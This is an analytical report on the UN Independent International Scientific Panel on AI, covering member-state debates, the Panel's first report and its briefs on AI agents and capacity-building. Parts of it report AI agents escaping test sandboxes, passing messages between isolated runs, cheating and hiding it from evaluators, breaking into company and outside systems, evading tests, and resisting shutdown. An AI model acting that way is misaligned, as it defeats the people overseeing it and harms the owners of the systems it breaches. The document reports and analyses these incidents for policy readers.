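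### Development and capacity-building

The Group of 77 and China saw the Panel as part of a much larger programme. In their February statement, they wanted the Panel's guidance to help developing countries build "technological autonomy" and close gaps in capacity, which in UN language means the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to do something for itself. They also asked for affordable financing, technology transfer and access to data.

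They reason that knowledge is of little use to a government that cannot act on it. A report may explain how to check a medical AI system for errors, but a country also needs people and computers to carry out the checks. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told the Assembly in June that developing countries understand best what it means to rely on "systems you did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control".

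These countries also have more to lose by going without AI. Delaying an AI tool that reads X-rays may leave patients undiagnosed in a district with no radiologist, but may do little harm at a hospital in a city with plenty of them. A report that dwelt on harms could give health ministries in both situations the same warning, even though they face very different choices. India asked the Panel to devote "equal attention" to the ways developing countries can benefit, and Morocco wanted to know what AI does for development as well as what it puts at risk.

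A focus on development also draws attention to different risks. Bangladesh's delegate asked about job losses in garment factories, freelancing and outsourced office work. These are large employers there, and a study of automation in American offices might have little relevance to them.

Iran's delegate said in February that the "voice of developing countries must be heard" and that these countries should benefit from impartial scientific guidance. In June the delegate asked how they could become equal partners in shaping the rules for AI, and wanted AI systems to respect national laws, religious diversity and state sovereignty. Iran had earlier wanted governments to control the choice of experts. That demand is consistent with impartial guidance only if the main threat to impartiality comes from rich countries and companies, and government control protects against it. The countries that stress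 independence see government control as one of the threats.

### What China wants

China also voted yes, but it is in a very different position from Uganda or Bangladesh. It has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, and its companies compete with American ones. In February its delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

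Ma Zhaoxu, China's deputy foreign minister, had set out its wider position at the launch of the Global Dialogue, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). Ma listed five principles:

- sovereign equality, so that every country may develop AI and take part in decisions about it
- respect for international law
- multilateralism, with the UN as "the main channel" for governing AI
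- a people-centred approach
- practical action, including training for developing countries

Under the second principle, Ma also called on countries to resist "overstretching" the idea of national security. This was almost certainly aimed at American limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Under the third, Ma wanted to build a global governance framework and standards step by step. China could use the Panel's findings to argue for these, though the Panel cannot create them itself.

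China has done some practical work on AI capacity-building. With Zambia, it leads a UN Group of Friends on the subject. According to the Chinese ambassador's speech to the group (Fu, 2026), by May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states. That is a modest number for two years. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of AI policy specialists at which it was suggested that China had done more for capacity-building by releasing AI models that anyone can download than through its diplomatic commitments.

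China's support for open models helps poorer countries, and it benefits Chinese companies by spreading their technology. A developing country can accept the help without sharing China's aims. But when China speaks through the Group of 77, it is hard to tell which demands come from the bloc's poorer members and which serve China's interests as a leading AI power.

### Independence as the source of legitimacy

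Speaking for the EU and its partners, Cyprus called on the 40 members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it said would be "essential to its legitimacy". The Panel cannot force anyone to act on its findings, so its influence depends on whether people believe them. If one government or company could shape a finding, other governments would have a reason to ignore it.

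In June, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) asked for safeguards to keep members' employers and other affiliated organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations, and for an explanation of how the Panel settles real scientific disagreements. It also asked whether the Panel would look beyond language models to robots and industrial AI. France wanted the Panel to be free of considerations of "power and money" and told it not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Switzerland said the Panel's role was not to draft political recommendations.

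The United Kingdom, speaking separately, asked the members to publish their procedures, which affect what a finding means. If the Panel reports "a broad consensus" that AI will destroy more office jobs than it creates, a finance ministry would want to know whether two members dissented or 15, and whether the Panel gave a company's study of its own product the same weight as an independent one. Without published rules, the ministry would have to trust the members' judgement, much as it now has to trust the companies.

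The delegate from Mexico, which belongs to neither large group, praised the Panel's "solid balance" of technical fields, disciplines and regions, and the range of technological development among its members' countries. On this view, a report gains authority partly because people from many kinds of country wrote it.

Non-Western governments also care about the Panel's independence. In June Pakistan asked for safeguards because large technology companies play such a big part in AI research, and Uganda wanted the Panel to resist "competing national or commercial monopolies". They worried mainly about influence from companies and powerful states, whereas in the 2025 negotiations richer countries had worried most about giving governments in general a way to influence the Panel.

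### Where the aims pull apart

The Panel produces one main report a year, so it has to choose its subjects. If it ranked them by what developing countries most need to know, it might begin with farming advice in local languages, or with the cheapest way for a small country to get computing power. It might instead begin with cyberattacks or AI agents that escape human control if it ranked subjects by the severity of the risk and the strength of the evidence. Either ranking would be scientific, and the resolution does not specify which criterion should take priority.

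Ranking subjects by the strength of the evidence also favours places where researchers already work. Indonesia's delegate pointed out that research on AI from developing countries remains limited, and the EU asked how the Panel would capture AI's effects where data is scarcer. A Panel that followed the largest body of research would write mostly about rich countries, even unintentionally. To choose subjects by need instead, it would have to write about some of them on thin evidence, and it would lose credibility if it hid this.

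The consultations before the first Global Dialogue give some idea of the division. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies and researchers, put safety first. A Panel guided by governments might therefore set different priorities from one guided by scientists. But the consultations were about the Dialogue's agenda, and a government that wants money and training from a UN meeting may still want a candid account of risks from a scientific panel.

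Governments also mean different things by capacity-building. The United Kingdom wanted the Panel to focus on access to scientific expertise, methods for evaluating AI and shared tools, "rather than infrastructure alone". The Group of 77 asked the co-chairs about financing, technology transfer and barriers created by intellectual property. The Panel can help with the UK's priorities by explaining which evaluation methods work and what they miss. It can review research on the Group of 77's questions, but it has no financing or patents to offer.

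The two large groups are not united on every issue either. India belongs to the Group of 77 but, like Switzerland, opposed policy prescription by the Panel. The EU suggested a brief on AI's positive contribution to development. In July the co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue saw agreement emerging that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments may still disagree about who should pay for that capacity.

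### Why American allies parted from Washington

American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. The allies did not directly answer the American objections in their speeches, so their reasons for rejecting those objections must partly be inferred.

The governments that voted yes had already won much of what they wanted in 2025. The Panel had no permanent assembly of governments above it, could not prescribe policy and stayed out of military AI. Many of these limits also reduced the dangers Washington described. A European government that had spent eight months negotiating the limits had little reason to vote against the result. The EU had also promised to support such work, and its *EU statement* (2025) described the Panel's creation as "delivering on our promise".

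Most allies also know less about frontier AI than the United States does, because most of the leading Western developers are American. Leaders of the G7 countries did have lunch with the heads of AI companies in France in June, and Canada takes part in an international network of AI institutes. But a lunch does not give governments a written assessment that other experts can check, and smaller allies such as Latvia and San Marino are not in the G7.

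Allied governments may also have thought they could protect the Panel's independence better by supporting it than by opposing it. If they had voted no, China and the Group of 77 would have been its main sponsors, and its members would naturally have looked to them for support. No ally gave this reason in February, but the EU questioned the co-chairs about conflicts of interest in June, which is consistent with it.

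A yes vote also did not commit any government to UN rules for AI. South Korea's delegate said in June that there was no need to "reinvent the wheel" where existing frameworks work, and asked the Panel to help identify those frameworks.

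## What the Panel's first report found

Governments that voted for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wanted a shared account of AI that they could all consult. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The report has 58 pages and 386 references. It describes rapid progress in AI, benefits that reach some countries far more than others, and weak methods for keeping the most advanced systems under control. It also lists seven areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

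### How the members wrote it

The members met once in person, for three days in Madrid in April, and more than 60 times online. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, opened the Madrid meeting in the lower house of parliament, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI to have "common rules for all", but the Panel is not allowed to give policy advice of that kind.

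The Panel says it worked for three months after its first meeting in March. Maria Ressa, the co-chair, told journalists at the launch that the members wrote the report "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the Panel on content.

The Panel has not explained how it chose its subjects. Shortly before the Madrid meeting, Menna El-Assady, a Panel member at ETH Zürich, spoke to Lennon and Mohamed (2026), in *Putting humans at the centre*, about AI that works in more languages and about watermarks that identify AI-made content. The report covers languages as one of its main subjects but mentions watermarks in only half a sentence.

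Members do not have to endorse every point in the report. In the disclaimer that states this, they describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which implies fuller agreement. It is safer to rely on the disclaimer and assume that some members doubt some of the findings.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel smoothed over disagreements it should have made visible. They want it to set out competing views and state how strong the evidence is for each. The Panel did a little of this, noting in its account of deepfakes in elections that experts disagree about how far AI-enabled interference explains recent cases.

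The members call the report preliminary because it is a baseline, written before they could consult widely with outside experts. In its FAQ, the Panel had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July. In its press release for the launch, it instead promised its "first comprehensive report in 2027", in time for the New York Dialogue that May (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

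The Panel's web page has the report's executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

### How fast AI is improving

The Panel did no research of its own, though UN News' *‘The science is here’* described the report as "fresh scientific evidence". The report's newest figures are from May 2026. Some of the most striking figures are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models.

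| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI | 8%, 16 months earlier | 45%, spring 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 36%, 2023 | About 95%, spring 2026 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Advanced mathematics | 19%, January 2025 | 88%, spring 2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | 22.6%, a year earlier | 83.1%, spring 2026 |

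Developers have released several stronger models since then, so all four scores are out of date. GPQA Diamond was already nearly useless for comparing the best models, because a score of 95% leaves little room for improvement. Mathematics test scores matter less now that AI can solve open research problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

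The Panel also uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. Since April 2024 the best models have gained about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. At the rate in the Panel's report, a five-point gain would take about four months.

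METR, an independent evaluator, provides another measure. It times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete in about half of its attempts. The Panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. An agent that can manage one-hour tasks today would manage eight-hour tasks in a year at the faster rate, but only tasks of just over three hours at the slower one.

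The Panel expected that agents would "soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks" if the trend continued. Part of that forecast had come true by December 2026, when the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI is also speeding up its own development. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. Those results date from late 2024, and the Panel calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". It also cites a report that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. Anthropic put the share for its own code at over 90% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

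Methods for checking these systems have improved more slowly. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests can pass a safety check and still be dangerous in use. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concludes that nobody can scientifically guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions.

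In software security, the same advanced AI models can help defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them. According to the Panel, such models had found many unknown flaws within weeks of testing, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

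The Panel reported that developers had restricted these models to selected organisations. That has partly changed. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the two were the same underlying model. It made Fable generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and kept Mythos for approved organisations.

The benefits in the report are also real, but most depend on something besides AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing care network could treat those it identified. A clinic with the same software but no eye specialist to refer patients to could diagnose the disease but would rarely get it treated.

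### Who controls AI and whom it serves

According to the Panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025 and 15% was in China, which leaves 10% for the rest of the world. The figures omit systems that researchers don't know about, and they go by location, so a data centre that an American company runs in another country does not count towards the American share.

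Development is similarly concentrated. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in all other countries 13. Companies made 91% of these models. ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA each have at least 80% of the world market for their step in the chip supply chain. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and NVIDIA designs them.

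The Panel argues from this that having access to AI is different from controlling it. A hospital in a country without its own models can subscribe to a foreign chatbot, but the supplier decides how well the chatbot handles the local language and what safeguards it has, and can withdraw the service.

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations to be included. Recent studies found that the gap in model performance between dominant and neglected languages was not narrowing.

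Errors can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data. A health ministry in Asmara can therefore learn very little from a model's good safety score in English.

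### Jobs in the United States and Denmark

The Panel contrasts two 2025 studies on employment. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, but two studies cannot show that. The American figure is for one age group, and a fall among people in their early twenties can disappear in an average for workers of all ages. The results may differ because the studies measured different groups, not because of Danish institutions. The Panel is more careful in its list of evidence gaps, where it writes that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

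Bengio told journalists that more recent studies found a small effect, mainly on young people and only in some countries. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. They attributed the gap to a lack of hiring, not layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. A lack of hiring fits the finding about young workers, who are most likely to be looking for a first job, but it does not show that AI is responsible.

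Many ministers will read only the executive summary, which is less reliable than the full text in at least two places. The summary states that automated chemistry labs have increased "the speed of materials discovery" tenfold, while the main text reports a tenfold increase in data throughput. A lab can produce ten times as much data without discovering ten times as many useful materials. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the main text gives a figure of roughly 60% since 1940, for the United States only.

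### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's central idea is the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it. By the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The Panel takes the idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs.

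The Panel describes an experiment in Türkiye that shows how early evidence can mislead. Nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, or without AI. During practice, the chatbot group did 48% better than the students without AI, and the tutor group did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the chatbot group did worse than the students who had practised without AI, a harm that the guided tutor reduced.

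A ministry that saw only the practice results might have bought the chatbot for every school. Waiting for the later assessment would have led to a better decision, but by then many students would have been using chatbots on their own for a year or more.

Waiting is most dangerous when nobody can undo the harm. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot recall the copies. The Panel warns that other people can then retrain the model for malicious purposes.

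Acting early is also risky, because a government may restrict something useful or prepare for a danger that never arrives. Ressa said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Bengio said that AI progress might level off within a month or continue at an exponential pace, and that governments need decisions that would work in either case. The dilemma does not settle whether acting too early is worse than acting too late. Guterres was less cautious at the launch, telling governments, "do not wait".

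Some measures are useful in both of Bengio's scenarios because they produce evidence. The Panel lists more realistic tests, research into how models reach their answers, monitoring after release and databases of AI incidents. A government that starts collecting incident reports now will know more in two years, whether or not AI has kept improving.

The dilemma does not explain every delay. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, so governments hardly need more research to know that the problem exists. Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* argues that governments lack political will. That is convincing for harms already documented, but less so for a deliberately created pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI, where researchers do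 not know how large the risk is.

### What the Panel cannot yet conclude

The Panel gives these seven areas as examples, so there are probably others.

| Area | What the evidence shows so far | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Gains on well-defined tasks | Whether they add up to gains for whole economies |
| Jobs | Declines for some young workers; past technologies also created work | The overall effect, and the quality of new jobs |
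| Chemical and biological misuse | AI is lowering the expertise needed | How large the risk is, and what would make a deliberate pandemic possible |
| Environment | Rising use of energy, water and minerals | The full footprint, for lack of standard measurements |
| Supply chain | It runs from mining to disposal, across many countries | Its full impact |
| Governance | More than 40 types of instruments exist | Which ones work |
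| People and society | Individual harms and case studies | How they add up to effects on trust and civic life |

Not all of these gaps will close with time. Ressa said they were mostly problems of access and standards. Companies could report energy and water use in a common format next year if governments or the industry agreed on one. Bengio wanted researchers outside the companies that build AI, including psychologists and social scientists, to do more work on its effects.

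The productivity forecasts in the report vary widely. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters, but describes its result inconsistently. The text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote gives it as total productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI.

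### Evidence or advice?

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which still allows them to describe options. For example, a report could present evidence that countries with testing centres found more faults in AI systems. It could also say that countries that want to find faults could set up testing centres, which is an option because it depends on the government's goal. It could not say that countries should set up testing centres, because that would be advice.

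In its chapter on governance, the Panel suggests a UN-based platform. It first lists places where developers, governments and scientists already meet, such as the AI summits and the bodies that set technical standards. It calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and concludes that more sustained processes "are needed". The Panel cites no research for these claims and does not compare a UN platform with alternatives such as a permanent secretariat for the summits. The passage is therefore mildly worded advice. It also favours the UN, which runs the Panel's secretariat, and this is a reason to expect more evidence.

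The Panel also writes that "multi-stakeholder financing", including a Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed, "may help" countries pool the data, money and computing power to develop AI. This is an option, since it matters only to governments that want to build AI together. The Panel offers no evidence that such financing would help, and does not discuss who would pay, who would decide how to spend the money, or how similar funds have performed in health or climate policy. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a largely favourable review, also treats the fund's financing and operation as open questions.

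Other passages break the rule more clearly by judging what governments should do. The Panel writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread and target it. It also says that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and argues against banning minors from all generative AI. The claim about the most urgent shift also goes beyond the evidence, because the Panel admits elsewhere that little is known about which governance instruments work.

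To its credit, the Panel does not propose a licence, a treaty or a new regulator. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio repeated that the Panel makes no recommendations. Ressa said leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

Most of the report supports that claim. But in Washington, where officials already suspect that UN assessments will lead to UN rules, a few sentences about what is "required" could do a lot of damage. The members could avoid this in 2027 by rewriting such sentences as options and citing the evidence for each.

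### Future dangers and present harms

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, and covers much less thoroughly the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They do not question those members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel ranked its subjects.

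The text is more balanced than this suggests. The executive summary describes sexual deepfakes, mental health crises and disinformation before catastrophic risk. One case study concerns dangerous cyber capabilities, while three others cover deaths linked to chatbots, deepfakes in elections and medical mistranslation. The report also discusses privacy, discrimination and children's rights at length.

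The criticism fits the launch better. The Panel led its press release with the warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, and Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm. Ressa's three headlines for journalists were speed, the concentration of power and the lack of guaranteed control.

A reasonable argument for that emphasis is that a catastrophe could be irreversible, so even a modest chance of one deserves early attention. The break-in at Hugging Face later that July, the subject of the Panel's first thematic brief, also made it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distant worry. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel does not explain how it decided which opportunities and risks to focus on. It says only that they were "some of the most pressing".

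They also wanted more about existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The Panel would probably answer that there is little evidence yet on how well such instruments work, and it has named their effectiveness as a subject for a future brief. Even so, a ministry drafting a law would have learned more from a comparison of those rules than from a count of over 40 types of instruments.

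### Relying on the companies' own data

The Panel warns that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and choose what to share with governments. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel's claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from the same companies or from organisations close to them, and that the Panel does not say how it corrected for this.

Some of that evidence comes from METR and Epoch AI, which do not build the models they measure but are not completely separate from the industry. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, and the Panel does not mention this next to the score.

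Outsiders can also check some company claims. OpenBSD's maintainers can confirm whether the old flaw Anthropic reported was real, and Mozilla counted the Firefox bugs itself. It is much harder to check how much of its own code a company writes with AI.

The Panel had little choice but to use company data, since it cannot test models or demand access to them. Leaving the data out would have made the report less informative about the most powerful systems. Labelling each figure with who produced it and who paid for it would have taken little effort, and would have let readers give a company's claim about its own product less weight than an independent test.

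### Wording that leaves people out

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's language hides the people who design, train and sell AI. He traces how official definitions of AI have lost references to human involvement. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 still describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition includes neither phrase and describes machines that "perceive, learn and act".

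Salvaggio's best example is the Panel's statement that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He points out that companies trained chatbots on human feedback that rewarded agreeable answers, and that executives then released them. A government that thinks chatbots developed sycophancy on their own has less reason to look at how companies train and sell them.

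The Panel does point to human choices elsewhere. It writes that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", a sentence Salvaggio himself quotes with approval. It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", citing an experiment in which additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive. At the launch, Bengio said that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

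Some of the wording is also more justified than Salvaggio allows. Developers did not set out to build models that resist being shut down, and they cannot yet reliably prevent it, so calling this behaviour simply "engineered" would suggest that they have more control than they do. A company can still be responsible for releasing a product whose behaviour it does not fully understand.

Salvaggio is right about many of the sentences, and the Panel could fix them without changing its findings. "Companies trained chatbots in ways that made them flatter users" is as scientific as the original and more accurate. His complaint about the workers who label training data is only partly fair. The Panel lists data annotation as part of the supply chain that needs further study, but it doesn't discuss the workers' conditions.

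### Remedies that could deepen dependence

The Panel documents how few companies control AI, then suggests ways to spread it more widely. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) describes this as a contradiction. A country can build its own data centre with a local firm and still depend on NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If technology companies contributed computing time and training to a Global Fund, poorer countries could get more AI but become more dependent on the same suppliers.

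One of the Panel's own suggestions supports his point. The Panel writes that cheaper access to companies' models and credits for computing time "may further help" local developers. The credits lower costs at first, but a developer who builds a product around one company's service may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

McNeil calls the fund the Panel's "proposed response", which overstates the Panel's commitment to it. The Panel gave the fund one tentative sentence. The Panel also discusses models with downloadable weights as a partial way out of dependence. A country can adapt these models and run them on its own machines, so sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot cut off access. The country would still need chips, and safeguards on such models are easier to remove.

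A country that refused all foreign investment would not gain control over AI either. It would probably still use foreign services, with less local expertise to judge them. The outcome depends on the terms of the investment. A fund that gave countries cash and let them choose their suppliers would create less dependence than one that gave them credits from a single company.

The Manushya Foundation goes further than McNeil. It wants the Panel's central finding to be about the ownership and business model of large technology companies, and argues that the fund would only hide the problem. The Panel could review research on who profits from AI and on whether competition law or public ownership has reduced concentration in other industries. It could not recommend breaking up the companies or taking over their computers without abandoning the rule against prescribing policy.

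## The thematic briefs and how governments have used the Panel's work

The Panel has published two thematic briefs while preparing its first full annual report for May 2027. The first, on AI agents, came out on 21 September 2026. The second, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, followed in late November. The Panel does not appear to have published a third by early December.

### The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

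AI companies test how well their agents can hack, because an agent that can break into computers could help criminals do so. They run these tests in closed environments that the agents should not be able to leave. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests escaped from such environments. According to the Panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they exchanged messages between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

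About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News report. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who can stop an AI company's decisions.

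The Panel cannot inspect a company's computers, so it relied on what the two companies disclosed, an investigation by METR, and wider research. METR's work gave the Panel an outside check on what the companies said. It had no such check for some of the figures in its July report.

### Three conditions for losing control

By loss of control, the Panel means that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. In the Panel's press release, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it:

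- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intend
- the capability to pursue that goal
- an environment that allows it

He said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The goal is the hardest of these to explain, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Panel looks for the cause in training. Developers reward an agent for scoring well, so it may learn to pursue the score in ways they never intended. It may find a way to score well without doing the task properly (reward hacking) or interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports this explanation, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

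Each condition has a different remedy. Developers can change how they train agents, hold back the most dangerous abilities, or secure the environment. A capable agent with a harmful goal can do little inside a computer it cannot leave. The Panel worries that securing the environment will get harder as agents become better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

### What the Panel concludes, and what it declines to predict

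For the Panel, the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The graver lesson is that agents may pick up their own goals from the way developers now train them, then knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable agents.

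The press release goes further and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". An incident at OpenAI, which had neglected basic security, is weak support for that claim, since a better-secured laboratory might have contained the same agents. But Anthropic was affected too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it searched roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Although these incidents are a tiny share of the records, they make carelessness at one company a less complete explanation.

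On severe loss of control, the Panel reports that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others consider them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It does not predict such a loss of control or estimate when one might happen. This reading of the evidence is right, because a handful of incidents cannot give a rate for an event that has never occurred. The Panel adds that this uncertainty is no reason to assume AI will stay controllable.

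It also finds that governance has to shift its focus from models to agents. A regulator can test a model by checking its answers, but the danger from an agent also depends on its tools, its access to other systems and the other agents it can reach. An agent's failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Two days after the Panel published the brief, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

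The Panel looks for remedies in other dangerous industries, such as aviation, where pilots report near misses so that every airline can learn from them. The Panel presents these practices as options and makes no recommendations, but its publicity was less careful. Panel member Qinghua Lu wrote in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and UN News reported that the Panel "calls for" stronger safeguards, so governments that read only the headline would have taken the brief for advice.

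### Did the agents or the company fail?

The sharpest criticism of the brief came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in the model. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, taking away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few rules.

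This is close to the Panel's account of reward hacking. The two sides disagree more about whom to hold responsible than about how the agents came to behave as they did. The Panel does attribute the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", but in a note on its wording, where few ministers will look.

Tucker and colleagues have good grounds to criticize the Panel's language. The Panel writes that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. The agents' messages do contain the word "sacrifice", but a language model can produce that word because it fits the context, with or without anything like willingness. The Panel could describe what the agents wrote and did without attributing a motive.

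They also argue that legal liability is reason enough to act, without appealing to disputed catastrophes. The Panel calls liability an established way to make those responsible bear the costs of unsafe activity. It adds that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. The possibility of such large losses limits liability as a remedy for catastrophes, but it is a poor reason to neglect liability for a break-in, where the damage was limited and the company is known.

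*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns investigators against the same framing, arguing that it could help a company defend itself. It lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*). The investigating bodies can demand documents that the Panel has no right to see. If the documents show that managers knew more in May than OpenAI has disclosed, the Panel will have to revise its account.

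### More than one route to AI capacity

The Panel's brief on AI capacity-building addresses governments that are unlikely ever to train a frontier model. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel says a country can use existing AI systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or build its own. The choice should depend on the problem, the country's resources and its priorities. For instance, a health ministry might buy a foreign system to draft letters but train its own small model to read chest X-rays.

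The Panel sees good reasons to consider smaller systems. Systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits, while nobody yet knows how much frontier models will raise the productivity of whole economies. A country can also adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

The Panel finds that data, and the rules for managing it, can be reused more than anything else a country might pay for. They also attract the least investment. A collection of medical conversations in Wolof, for example, could help developers adapt one model this year and a better one in three years, when the chips bought for the first might be out of date.

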